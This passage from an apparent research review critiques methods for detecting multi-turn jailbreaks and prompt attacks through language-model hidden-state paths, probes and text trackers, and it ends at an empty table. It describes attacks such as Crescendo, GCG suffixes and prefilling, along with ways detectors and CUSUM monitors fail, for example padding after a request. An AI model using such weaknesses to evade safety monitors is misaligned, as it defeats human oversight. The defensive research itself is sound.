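The path features also failed to transfer to other models. Classifiers that used only these features had F1 scores between 62.7 and 73.1 percent on the model they were trained on, but averaged 50.4 percent on the others. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. If these scores count conversations, a rule that flagged everything in the mixed test set would have an F1 of 69.8 percent, so the classifiers would beat it by at most 3.3 points even on the model they were trained on. Part of the transfer failure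 may come from using raw distances, and dividing them by each model's typical step length would be an easy test.

Labeling each turn separately greatly reduced false alarms. Detectors trained with a label for every turn (harmless, steering toward harm, or openly harmful) caught 96 to 98 percent of synthetic attacks and flagged 0.5 to 2 percent of harmless conversations. When every turn of an attack had the same label, detectors caught all the attacks but flagged 50 to 59 percent of harmless conversations, as one would expect, because using one label teaches the classifier to treat an attacker's innocent opening questions as an attack.

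The comparison does not show that the middle category is necessary, because labelling each turn as harmful or not would avoid the same mistake. The real chats in the training data are labelled this way. The middle category, steering turns, is also the hardest to agree on. When three other language models relabelled 531 turns, they recognised 65 to 86 percent of the steering turns, compared with 80 to 89 percent of the openly harmful ones.

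### Length and lead time

Kulkarni's controls for conversation length don't remove the main confound, which is the number of turns. Cutting inputs at 4,096 tokens limits the text but not the number of turns, and removing the turn number doesn't help because path length and average speed together still determine it.

A breakdown of the real chats by length is more informative.

| Turns | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
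|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 53–58% | 4.6–5.7% |
| 11 to 20 | 55–66% | 3.9–6.1% |
| 21 or more | 31–42% | 0–2.9% |

Detection and false-alarm rates are both lowest in the longest chats, so the detector isn't simply treating long conversations as attacks. Kulkarni's explanation is that harmless movement accumulates in long conversations and hides the attack. That could explain the missed attacks but not the drop in false alarms. Most long chats in the training data may also have been harmless, and the classifier may have learned to treat a long path as a sign of safety. Length would then still affect the score, by making the classifier less likely to flag an attack. Comparing the detector with a snapshot in each length band, on both real and synthetic data, would separate these explanations.

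Lead time here is the number of turns between the alarm and the first turn labeled openly harmful in the script. The detectors raised an early alarm in 22 to 26 percent of the original synthetic attacks, which had 1.9 steering turns on average. Kulkarni then generated 329 attacks with a longer build-up.

| Model | Early alarms, 1.9 steering turns | Mean lead | Early alarms, 6.7 steering turns | Mean lead |
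|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 0.18 turns | 66% | 1.25 turns |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 26% | 0.31 turns | 77% | 1.50 turns |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 26% | 0.22 turns | 80% | 1.64 turns |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 0.13 turns | 83% | 1.56 turns |

Much of the improvement comes from the longer build-up, which gives the detectors more chances to raise an alarm. If each steering turn had the same independent chance of about 13 percent of triggering an alarm, 24 percent of attacks would trigger an early alarm within 1.9 turns and 62 percent within 6.7 turns. The observed average for the longer attacks is about 77 percent, somewhat better than this simple model predicts.

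The longer build-up also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. These attacks ran for 14 to 20 turns, so measuring the false alarm rate would require harmless conversations of the same length. For Llama on the original data, lead time averaged 0.7 turns for gradual escalation but −0.3 for attacks that misuse tools, which means that, on average, the alarm came too late for the latter. Because the attacks are replayed scripts, none of these alarms shows that the model would have complied.

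### Distance and direction

Kulkarni concludes that only the distance the hidden state travels matters and that the direction of travel carries no consistent signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, found that the state clearly moves toward the harmless region. The two findings are compatible, because a state can travel unusually far and still end up in the harmless region.

The evidence that direction is unimportant is weak, though. None of the five features measures the direction of a step, and the classifier flags most harmless conversations without the full hidden state, which includes the position along every direction. A fair test would add each step's projection onto a harmfulness direction and check whether this improves detection beyond using the full hidden state and the step lengths.

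Bullwinkel's result comes from only five attacks, all of one type, on one model and its hardened version. Husieva and Alvarez's comparison suggests that different attack programs move the hidden state in different directions. Kulkarni may therefore be right that no single direction works for every attack, even if direction is useful within each type.

Bullwinkel's finding does create a problem for monitors that add up risk over turns. If an attack keeps the conversation looking harmless, there may be little risk to add up. These monitors often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

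$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa).$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ is the log odds that turn $t$ is harmful, $\kappa$ is the average log odds in harmless conversations, and the monitor raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a fixed level. Suppose $\kappa$ is −3 and the alarm level is 4. A turn with a 10 percent probability of harm has log odds of −2.2, so it adds 0.8 to $G_t$. Five such turns trigger an alarm, although none looks dangerous alone. A harmless discussion of computer security with the same log odds would also trigger one.

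*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on 6,000 conversations with six models, focusing on persona and role-play attacks. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1 percent of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and in 15.1 percent of the others. The method depends on harmfulness drifting upward over the conversation, which didn't happen here because each turn was polite and looked harmless. The alarms in conversations without a successful jailbreak may not all be mistakes if some of those conversations were failed attacks, but the monitor did not predict which conversations would end in a jailbreak.

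A running sum of risk scores may be more informative when the scores are based on hidden states. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) projects the hidden state of Qwen 2.5 7B onto five directions related to safety and adds 64 learned features. A small network turns these into a risk score for each turn, and the scores are added up with a CUSUM. When the total is high but not yet conclusive, a second network simulates three more turns with typical attack messages and with typical harmless ones. A large gap between the two simulations triggers an early alarm.

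SafeDream's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.92 on three sets of attacks paired with harmless conversations on the same topics. Its alarms came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply. TARS, the closest competitor, which retrains the model to resist attacks, had a lead of 0.31 to 0.55 turns.

SafeDream also flagged more harmless conversations than TARS (6.6 to 8.0 percent versus 4.2 to 5.9 percent, depending on the set), so a lower alarm threshold could account for some of its extra lead time. The eight competing methods either classify the text of each turn separately or retrain the model. None is a snapshot probe on the same hidden states, so the results don't show how much the accumulation and simulation add.

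### Trackers that read only text

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker of the same name from the security company Highflame. The tracker turns each user message into an embedding and passes the embeddings one by one to a recurrent network. The network updates a running summary of 2,048 numbers per layer at every turn, so it can learn to use the order of the messages.

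DeepContext was tested on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. It caught 83 percent of the attacks, and 86 percent of the conversations it flagged were attacks. That implies about 28 false alarms, a false-positive rate of roughly 3.5 percent. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best competing filters. It takes 19 milliseconds per turn and runs on a small graphics card.

These figures look similar to Kulkarni's, but the test sets differ too much for a direct comparison. DeepContext's results may also be confounded by length, because the attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four. A recurrent network can learn to count its updates, so this evaluation also needs a baseline that uses only turn count. The training data included other samples from some of the test sources, which gave DeepContext an advantage over filters not trained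 on those sources.

Giving an ordinary classifier more of the conversation didn't help in this test. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.51 with the last five turns and 0.42 with the full conversation, and three other language models did no better with the full conversation than with five turns. Albrethsen and colleagues think the harmless early turns dilute the signal.

Training a classifier on whole conversations gives much better results. Hu, Salih and colleagues at Zscaler, another security company, encode each turn separately and then combine the turns with attention (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, 2026). On 14,038 conversations, their detector had an F1 of 0.94, 0.07 above Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false-positive rate. This is a far stronger text baseline than the word counts in Kulkarni's comparison, and a detector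 based on hidden-state paths should have to beat something like it on the same conversations.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites work that raises a more basic doubt about tracking escalation. That work found that a multi-turn jailbreak is roughly equivalent to repeating a single-turn attack, with the chance of success rising toward a ceiling as the attempts add up. If that is right, persistence would be a better warning sign than a gradual change in the messages, and the number of suspicious turns could explain much of what researchers attribute to the path.

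### Later tests on realistic conversations

Several studies from late 2026 test parts of the same argument, but none repeats Kulkarni's comparison of a snapshot with and without path features at matched false-positive rates. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest support for his warning about synthetic data. Its detector uses a different internal signal, the gradient, which describes how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its tendency to begin a compliant reply. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the detector scores a message by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

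They tested the detector on 537 multi-turn attacks written by people. Against 183 synthetic harmless conversations, the AUROC was 0.98 when each score covered three user messages. Against 2,000 real chats with a similar distribution of lengths, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and the threshold chosen on synthetic data flagged 91 percent of these real chats. Kulkarni's detector failed in almost the same way. The synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long and stayed on everyday topics, so they differed from the attacks in both length and content.

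On Llama 3.1 8B, this detector worked better when it scored each user message alone and kept the highest score (AUROC 0.81) than when it scored all the user messages together (0.74). On Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring them together worked better, but the best AUROC was only 0.59.

Gradual attacks were much harder to detect. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, the AUROC was 0.50 with single messages, which is no better than chance. With three messages at a time it was 0.31, meaning the detector usually scored the attacks below ordinary chats. Length could explain some of this, because the attacks had a median of only three turns and longer chats have more chances to produce a high score. But scoring all the messages together, which gives each conversation one score, also had an AUROC of 0.32. The detector is not given the model's replies, where much of the harmful content in these attacks appears.

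In a smaller test, *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) found that a detector made fewer errors when it scored the current message together with all earlier user messages rather than alone. False positives fell from 51.2 to 22.0 percent and missed attacks from 6.3 to 4.2 percent. The percentages imply a test set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, so the detector missed three fewer attacks. The improvement came from reading more text, not from measuring speed or direction. A snapshot probe on the full conversation also reads that text.

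Google has put activation probes into use without path features. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over the whole input can hide a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues instead used the highest score from any token or short run of tokens. They also trained on multi-turn attacks and on harmless conversations that resemble them, though they say they have not fully solved the problem of multi-turn data. In about 8 percent of cases, the probe's score is inconclusive and the conversation goes to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at around a fiftieth of the cost.

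## Paths within one response and across layers

Studies of long conversations rarely compare a trajectory method with a snapshot probe on the same data. Such comparisons are more common in studies of a single prompt or response, where the paths run across tokens or layers instead of turns.

Their results may not carry over to conversations. A long reply gives thousands of points and a conversation perhaps 20, so a measure of trend or volatility that works over tokens may be too noisy over turns. The model also writes every token of its reply, whereas in a conversation a new user message arrives before each point and causes much of the movement. A path over layers involves no passage of time, so it can't show whether a path gives earlier warning. But every prompt passes through the same number of layers, which removes the length confound.

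### A probability curve over the reasoning

Chrabąszcz and colleagues used seven reasoning models to test whether a path over tokens predicts the final answer better than a single reading. Their running-maximum probe gives a probability of harm, or of a mathematical error, after every token of the prompt and the reasoning. The path is therefore a sequence of probabilities rather than full hidden states.

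They summarise each curve by its level, trend, volatility and final value, the differences between the early, middle and late thirds of the reasoning, and any jump where the prompt ends. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, then predicts the outcome from these features.

Suppose a curve has the readings 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The table gives some of its features, and the same features for the readings in reverse order.

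| Feature | Original order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Variance | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Slope per reading | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Last value | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Last value divided by maximum | 0.33 | 0.56 |

If the random forest's advantage comes from the mean, maximum or variance, it is due to pooling rather than the shape of the curve.

The static baseline is the last value of the same curve. Both methods use the same probe, which learned from labelled examples set in a template, but the random forest has extra training data from curves labelled by what each model did. A fair baseline would fit a simple classifier to the last value using those same labels.

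### Where the 21.7 points come from

For harmfulness, the researchers trained probes on each of four datasets and tested them on all four with seven models, for a total of 112 combinations. In 34 of them, the static probe had an AUROC below 70 (50 is chance). The trajectory classifier did better in all 34, by 21.7 points on average.

Choosing the cases where the baseline did worst makes any second method look good, and some of those baselines were worse than guessing. The table shows results on the Aegis dataset for probes trained on a different dataset, WildGuardMix.

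| Model | Last value of the curve | Trajectory classifier trained on WildGuardMix | Trajectory classifier trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Llama and Qwen models (mean) | 76.9 | 81.6 | 88.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.7 | 80.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 46.2 | 83.5 | 90.7 |

For Gemma 4 12B, reversing the probe's sign would raise the AUROC from 30.7 to 69.3, which is 39 of the 50 points gained by the classifier trained on WildGuardMix. Knowing to reverse the sign requires labels from Aegis, which that classifier didn't have, so it did recover information that the last value had lost. But its features also cover the prompt and the average over the reasoning, and either could have supplied that information without the curve's shape.

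For the other five models, the classifier trained on WildGuardMix gained 4.7 points, and training on Aegis added another 7.2. More than half of the total gain therefore came from labels in the target domain. In the opposite direction, a classifier trained on Aegis and tested on WildGuardMix averaged 91.8 over all seven models, the same as the static probe.

The researchers wanted to look inside the model partly because its written reasoning can be misleading. In 3 to 12 percent of samples, safe-looking reasoning led to a harmful answer or harmful-looking reasoning led to a safe one. The static probe and the trajectory classifier each caught about 40 percent of these cases at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The trajectory classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

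### Trend and volatility in mathematics

For mathematical errors, the researchers trained the trajectory classifier on six categories of the MATH dataset and tested it on the seventh. It beat the static probe in 38 of 49 combinations of model and category, by 6.3 points on average. This result is better evidence of a general benefit than the 21.7 points, since it doesn't come from selecting the weakest baselines. But the classifier again had an advantage, because its labeled training data came from other MATH problems while the probe's came from a different dataset.

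The gain mostly vanished when the classifier was trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, or the reverse. None of the five Llama and Qwen models gained in either direction. The two Gemma models gained 24.3 and 56.6 points on GSM8K. Scores cannot exceed 100, so the static probe must have scored 43.4 or less where the gain was 56.6, which means at least one static probe was again worse than guessing.

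Across the seven models, the gain (the trajectory score minus the static probe's score) had a correlation of −0.93 with the static score on GSM8K and −0.89 on MATH. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this as a sign that trajectories help where static probes are weak. But a strong negative correlation is likely anyway, because the static score is subtracted to compute the gain. If the two scores were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be −0.71.

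The most important features differ completely between the two tasks. For harmfulness, they describe where the curve ends, such as its last value and the ratio of that value to the maximum. Two of the six groups of features were enough to reach the best performance. For mathematics, the most important features describe volatility, such as how often the curve crosses its mean. Mathematical reasoning traces vary sixfold in length, so a baseline that uses only token count would be a useful check on these features.

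### Drift toward a harmful region during the reply

Some jailbreaks look harmless until the model starts to answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, describe a monitor that follows the hidden state during the reply. They first recorded the states of 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions and fitted a region to each group. The risk at token $t$ is

$$r_t = d_{\text{harmless}}(h_t) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t),$$

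where each $d$ is the distance to the centre of a region, adjusted for how widely the region spreads in each direction. The risk rises as the state leaves the harmless region and approaches the harmful one.

At the end of the prompt, the average jailbreak was often still in the harmless region. It then moved toward the harmful region, almost immediately in Vicuna 7B and after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B. The jailbreak curves come from replies that became harmful, so the movement may just reflect the harmful text. A smooth average could also hide sudden jumps at different tokens in different replies, as with drift over turns.

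TrajGuard averages the risk score over eight layers and a window of eight tokens, then smooths it further. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the monitor pauses the reply and asks the model itself to judge whether the text so far is safe. The monitor ends the reply if the model judges it unsafe, and otherwise resets the score.

Across 12 types of attack and four models, TrajGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 65 percent to about 5 percent, a reduction of 92 percent. Qwen3Guard, a text filter that read only the prompt, lowered it to 8 percent. TrajGuard's average defence rate was 95 percent, but this counts every failed attack, including those that would have failed anyway. With no defence, the rate would be 35 percent.

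The judge accounts for much of the low false-alarm rate. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, TrajGuard wrongly stopped 1.5 percent more replies than the undefended model refused. In a test on Vicuna without the judge, the false-positive rate on harmless questions rose by 18.4 points. When the judge checked the text every 40 tokens without the hidden-state monitor, the rate rose by 1.0 point, the same as with the full system. The monitor's clearest benefit in this test was cutting the added time per reply from 750 to 190 milliseconds.

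Liu and colleagues compare TrajGuard with text filters and prompting methods, but not with a probe on the same hidden states. The risk score is a smoothed measure of hidden-state position, with no term for the speed or direction of movement. The results therefore support monitoring hidden states during the reply more than tracking their path.

### Jailbreaks missed at the last token

A probe at the last token of the prompt can miss evidence that was easy to read at earlier tokens. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained such probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on 900 jailbreaks that each placed a harmful request inside a template, such as a role-play. The probes caught about 95 percent of the requests without the templates but far fewer with them.

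Enlarging the probe didn't solve the problem. Raising its internal width from 64 to 1,024 increased detection from 72 to 78 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 64 to 56 percent for OLMo 3 7B.

Doda then applied the same probe at every token. Doda could locate the original request word for word in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks across the three models. In all 279, the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request, even though its score at the last token was low.

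This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the probe also gave a high score to at least one token in every safe XSTest prompt. Classifying each prompt by its highest token score would flag all the safe prompts along with all the jailbreaks. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores on other tokens may mean little. Comparing the harmful requests with equally long passages from safe prompts would show how much the requests stand out.

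A hidden Markov model did much better. It treats a sequence as switching between a few unobserved conditions, each of which tends to produce its own kind of reading. (These conditions are usually called hidden states, but they have nothing to do with a language model's hidden states.) Doda reduced each token's hidden state to 64 numbers with PCA and fitted one two-condition model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. The score of a new prompt is

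$$s = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\right],$$

where $z_{1:T}$ is the sequence of reduced states for its $T$ tokens. A positive score means the sequence is more likely under the harmful model. Doda set the alarm threshold on the plain training prompts, without using any jailbreaks.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught: last token | Jailbreaks caught: Markov model | Safe prompts flagged: last token | Safe prompts flagged: Markov model |
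|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The Markov model caught 90 to 94 percent of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed. It also flagged fewer safe prompts, so a lower threshold can't explain the improvement.

But the comparison changes two things at once, since the Markov model uses all the tokens as well as their order. The model could succeed mainly because many individual tokens resemble those in harmful prompts. Scoring each token separately and averaging the scores would test this.

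Another problem is that all the jailbreaks use a template and none of the safe prompts do, so the Markov model's scores might reflect how unusual or long a prompt is. Within each group of prompts, the correlation between length and score ranged from −0.03 to 0.48, which doesn't rule out an effect of length between groups. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would test this directly. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector, and lists length-controlled jailbreaks as future work.

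### Level and motion across layers

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) gives the most careful separation of position from movement. Sim and Park tested nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on seven sets of safe and unsafe prompts, reading the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. At each layer, they measured how far the state lay on the safe or unsafe side of a decision boundary in three ways: by distance to the average safe and unsafe states, by similarity to the nearest training examples, and with a linear probe.

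Each prompt has three curves over the layers. Seven features of each curve describe its level, such as the final value and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Two describe its motion toward the unsafe side, and four describe its shape, such as the total distance moved. A linear classifier combines the resulting 39 numbers.

The table shows how well each group of features worked alone and in combination. To measure performance on unseen benchmarks, the researchers trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The last column covers only the three hardest benchmarks.

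| Features | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, unseen benchmarks | Unsafe prompts caught at 5% false positives, hard unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.851 | 0.776 | 16.7% |
| Motion | 0.900 | 0.795 | 27.2% |
| Level | 0.954 | 0.898 | 29.8% |
| Level and motion | 0.955 | 0.898 | 30.4% |
| All | 0.955 | 0.898 | 29.1% |

Motion predicts well alone but adds almost nothing once the level is known. The final level equals the starting level plus all the changes between layers, so features of motion partly measure the level indirectly. Sim and Park count the net change from first to last layer as a feature of level, so their result shows only that the motion between layers adds little beyond the level and that net change.

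Adding motion and shape to level helped only slightly. Across 23,481 predictions on familiar benchmarks, it corrected 108 mistakes and introduced 62, for a net improvement of 0.2 percent.

Most of Geometry-Lite's gain over the best single-layer probe came from combining scores across layers. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, Geometry-Lite caught 75.0 percent of unsafe prompts, while the best single-layer probe (average AUROC 0.941) caught 68.6 percent. A classifier that simply combined one linear-probe score per layer caught 74.7 percent.

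Sim and Park also trained a recurrent network on the full vectors of change between layers. It scored 0.945 on familiar benchmarks and 0.897 on unseen ones, where it nearly matched Geometry-Lite. This is the study's strongest result for motion, but the network can recover most of the position by adding up the changes, so it doesn't isolate motion either.

One can run the same experiment across turns by replacing the boundary distance at each layer with a projection at each turn, as long as the conversations have the same number of turns.

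### Refusal signals before the end of the prompt

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, make a stronger claim for paths across layers and tokens. They took pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", copied hidden states from the harmful prompt into the same position in the harmless one, three layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused the harmless request.

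Across 40 pairs, copying worked best at the harmful word and, in the middle layers, at the tokens just after it. The effect weakened at later tokens and partly returned at the last one. The layers where copying worked were also deeper for later tokens. This is causal evidence that a refusal can start from states well before the end of the prompt.

Attacks such as GCG add an optimised string of characters after a harmful request. The string can change the last token's state but not the states of the tokens before the string, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Hu and colleagues built a detector, SALO, to find the signal in those earlier states. It scans small patches of neighbouring layers and tokens and keeps the strongest response to each learned pattern. Its training data excluded prompts marked as jailbreaks.

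The table gives the share of attacks caught on Llama 3.1 8B, with each method's threshold set to flag 10 percent of safe XSTest prompts. The simplified version of SALO uses one layer and one token at a time, so it can't detect a pattern that spans several positions. Prefilling is an attack that starts the model's reply with words of agreement, and AutoDAN generates natural-sounding jailbreaks.

| Attack | Linear probe | SALO, one position at a time | Full SALO |
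|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 93.4% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Prefilling | 87.3% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| GCG | 64.2% | 80.0% | 85.4% |
| AutoDAN | 98.8% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

On GCG, the simplified version achieves 16 of the 21 points that SALO gains over the linear probe. So those 16 points come from searching every position with a larger classifier, and at most 5 come from patterns across neighbouring layers and tokens. On direct requests and prefilling, the simplified version does slightly better than full SALO.

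SALO also shows that taking a maximum over tokens can work when the classifier is trained with that maximum. Doda's probe failed with the same operation because it was trained only on last tokens.

### Does harmfulness build up with depth?

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) argue that the shape of the path across layers is itself informative. They fit a separate harm direction at each layer and project the last token's state onto it. The projection rises steadily with depth for harmful prompts and stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. Their detector, HERALD, uses seven features of this curve, including its final value, its average, how consistently it rises, and the first layer where it passes a threshold.

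Each layer has its own direction, so the readings don't lie along a single axis. The curve could rise because the state is moving toward harm, or because the directions fitted at later layers separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly.

Their own comparisons show a small benefit from the full curve. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over eight benchmarks except in the last column. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts.

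| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B, WildJailbreak only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection at the last layer | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 | |
| Full curve | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 98.4 |

The full curve scores 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than the best single layer. On WildJailbreak it scores 2.1 points higher than the last layer, but a better choice of layer might narrow that gap. HERALD's lead over competing hidden-state methods also comes largely from its projections. On Llama, the better of two competitors had an F1 of 82.0, and the last-layer projection alone accounts for 2.7 points of HERALD's 4.3-point lead.

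HERALD relies on the last token, which makes it vulnerable to padding after the request, and no feature of the layer path can fully fix this. When Mohammad and Bayazıt added 200 harmless tokens after the request, HERALD's F1 on Llama fell from 86.3 to 81.5. A simpler version that kept only the highest projection over all layers fell from 85.9 to 83.8, so it did better than the full set of path features at that amount of padding.

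## Predicting when an agent will fail its task

Agent runs suit trajectory measurements because they have one hidden state per action and usually a clear outcome. Liang and colleagues used them to test whether two measures, the step cosine and the slope of the dispersion, differ between successful and failed runs. Failure means a wrong final result and is separate from cheating.

The experiments covered four tasks. In the maths and coding tasks, a simulated user reveals the problem piece by piece, so an early wrong assumption can derail the conversation. The other two tasks come from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, looking up and changing database records while following company policy. The agents ran on Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.1 8B.

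### Step cosines and dispersion in failed runs

Failed runs had lower average step cosines in all six combinations of task and model. Their dispersion slopes were also lower, but not significantly so on the airline task.

| Task | Step cosine, successes minus failures | Slope difference significant? | AUROC of the step cosine if runs vary by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.047 | Yes | 0.63 |
| Coding | 0.148 | Yes | 0.85 |
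| Retail, Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | Yes | 0.58 |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 0.035 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 0.049 | No (p = 0.30) | 0.64 |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 0.088 | No (p = 0.057) | 0.73 |

The AUROCs in the last column are illustrative. Liang and colleagues report group averages and p-values instead, so the calculation assumes that each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. They could easily report the actual AUROCs by dividing the statistic from their Mann-Whitney test by the number of success-failure pairs.

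They conclude from the lower step cosines that failing agents reverse direction more often. But independent noise around a fixed point gives an average step cosine of −1/2, and the cutoffs in their later experiment, between −0.10 and −0.25, suggest that typical values are well above that. In the model with a fixed point, a step cosine of −0.20 means the state keeps 60 percent of its previous deviation from that point, and −0.23 means it keeps 54 percent. The 0.03 gap on the retail task could therefore arise simply because successive messages have slightly less in common in failed runs.

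### Turn alignment and run length

Failed runs were longer than successful ones, so Liang and colleagues align runs by turn. This lets them compare the step cosines of failed and successful runs at the same turn (turn 5, for example), as they do in a plot for the maths task.

Their main comparison uses averages over whole runs, which reintroduces the effect of run length, especially on the dispersion slope. Suppose dispersion rises quickly and then levels off, with values of 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on toward 20. A line fitted to the first five values has a slope of 2.25, while one fitted to the first ten has a slope of 0.85. A longer run would therefore have a lower slope even if it followed the same path as a shorter one.

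Failed runs are longer and have lower slopes, so this effect could explain part of the difference. Comparing slopes at a fixed turn, using only runs that are still going, would remove the effect.

### Which actions show the difference

Liang and colleagues also asked whether the difference depends on what the agent is doing. They sorted its actions into reading from the database, writing to it, replying to the customer, and transferring the customer to a human, then examined every window of three consecutive actions.

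The two measures separated failed runs from successful ones best in windows of three consecutive replies. These windows were also more common in failed runs. On the retail task, they made up 8.2 percent of windows in failed runs and 3.6 percent in successful ones, compared with 23.6 and 9.1 percent on the airline task. Windows of three database lookups were common in both groups, but in those windows the measures hardly separated failed runs from successful ones.

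Much of this information is available without hidden states. A monitor could count consecutive replies in the agent's log. On the airline task, 29.2 percent of windows in successful runs included a transfer to a human, compared with 7.5 percent in failed runs. Database writes were far more common in failed runs. The mix of actions also affects the step cosine, because alternating between customer messages and tool results makes the path turn back and forth. A classifier using only action counts would be a useful baseline.

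The results for individual windows are also less stable than they look. With 20 action patterns and two measures, about two comparisons per task would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance. The dispersion slope separated airline windows better than retail windows, the opposite of the result for whole runs.

### Deciding when the agent should reason at length

The Qwen3 models can write out long reasoning before acting or skip it. Liang and colleagues used the step cosine and the dispersion slope to choose between these modes at each turn on τ-Bench. One trigger started long reasoning when the step cosine fell below a cutoff, and another did so when the dispersion slope rose above its own cutoff. A third used a classifier trained on both measures and the last three actions. All three also made the agent reason on its first two turns, before the step cosine can be computed.

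The table gives success rates in percent. The averages give equal weight to the four settings.

| When the agent reasons at length | Retail, 14B | Airline, 14B | Retail, 32B | Airline, 32B | Average | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.6 | 19.6 | 34.7 | 13.6 | 24.1 | 104,800 |
| First two turns only | 36.1 | 34.8 | 40.5 | 28.0 | 34.8 | 99,500 |
| Always | 30.7 | 35.6 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 35.3 | 104,100 |
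| Slope trigger | 39.3 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 94,800 |
| Step-cosine trigger | 39.7 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 91,900 |
| Trained classifier | 39.8 | 42.0 | 40.5 | 36.4 | 39.7 | 96,400 |

The paper's main result is a rise in success from 24.1 percent, for agents that never reason at length, to 39.6 percent, for agents using the better of the two geometric triggers in each setting. The step-cosine trigger alone averages 39.4 percent, so choosing the better trigger adds little. The size of the gain depends far more on the baseline. Reasoning on the first two turns already raises success by 10.7 points, and the step-cosine trigger adds another 4.5. The trigger beats constant reasoning by 4.1 points on average, but does slightly worse on the airline task with the 32B model.

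Even the gain of about 4 points may be an overestimate, because the researchers tried several cutoffs and reported the best one for each setting. For the 14B model on the retail task, cutoffs of −0.15, −0.20 and −0.25 gave success rates of 38.8, 39.7 and 36.3 percent. The airline success rates are all multiples of 0.4 percent, which is consistent with 250 runs. With that many runs, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 4 points if the runs are independent.

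On the retail task with the 14B model, triggering reasoning when the agent's predicted next action was a database lookup did nearly as well as triggering it by step cosine (39.3 percent compared with 39.7 percent). The same rule reached only 35.2 percent on the airline task, where reasoning before replies worked better (37.2 percent).

The slope trigger's results cast doubt on the idea that these methods work by detecting imminent failure. The trigger starts long reasoning when the slope is high, which was typical of successful runs, yet it scored 3.3 points higher than reasoning only on the first two turns. Perhaps agents benefit from reasoning on some turns and acting quickly on others. Liang and colleagues did not test this by having agents reason equally often at randomly chosen turns. They also did not try a trigger based on a snapshot probe.

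### Path features against a pooled probe

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) compared path features directly with a probe in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* They tested three small coding models on Bash, SQL and Python tasks, with up to ten turns per run. One classifier used 28 features of the path, including distances between states, cosine similarities and directness. Another, a pooled probe, averaged the hidden states at the ends of the agent's actions, reduced the average to 64 numbers and predicted success from those.

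They also tested two methods that use only the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. One used the average probability, and the other used 48 features of how the probabilities changed over the run. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| Input | Bash | SQL | Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
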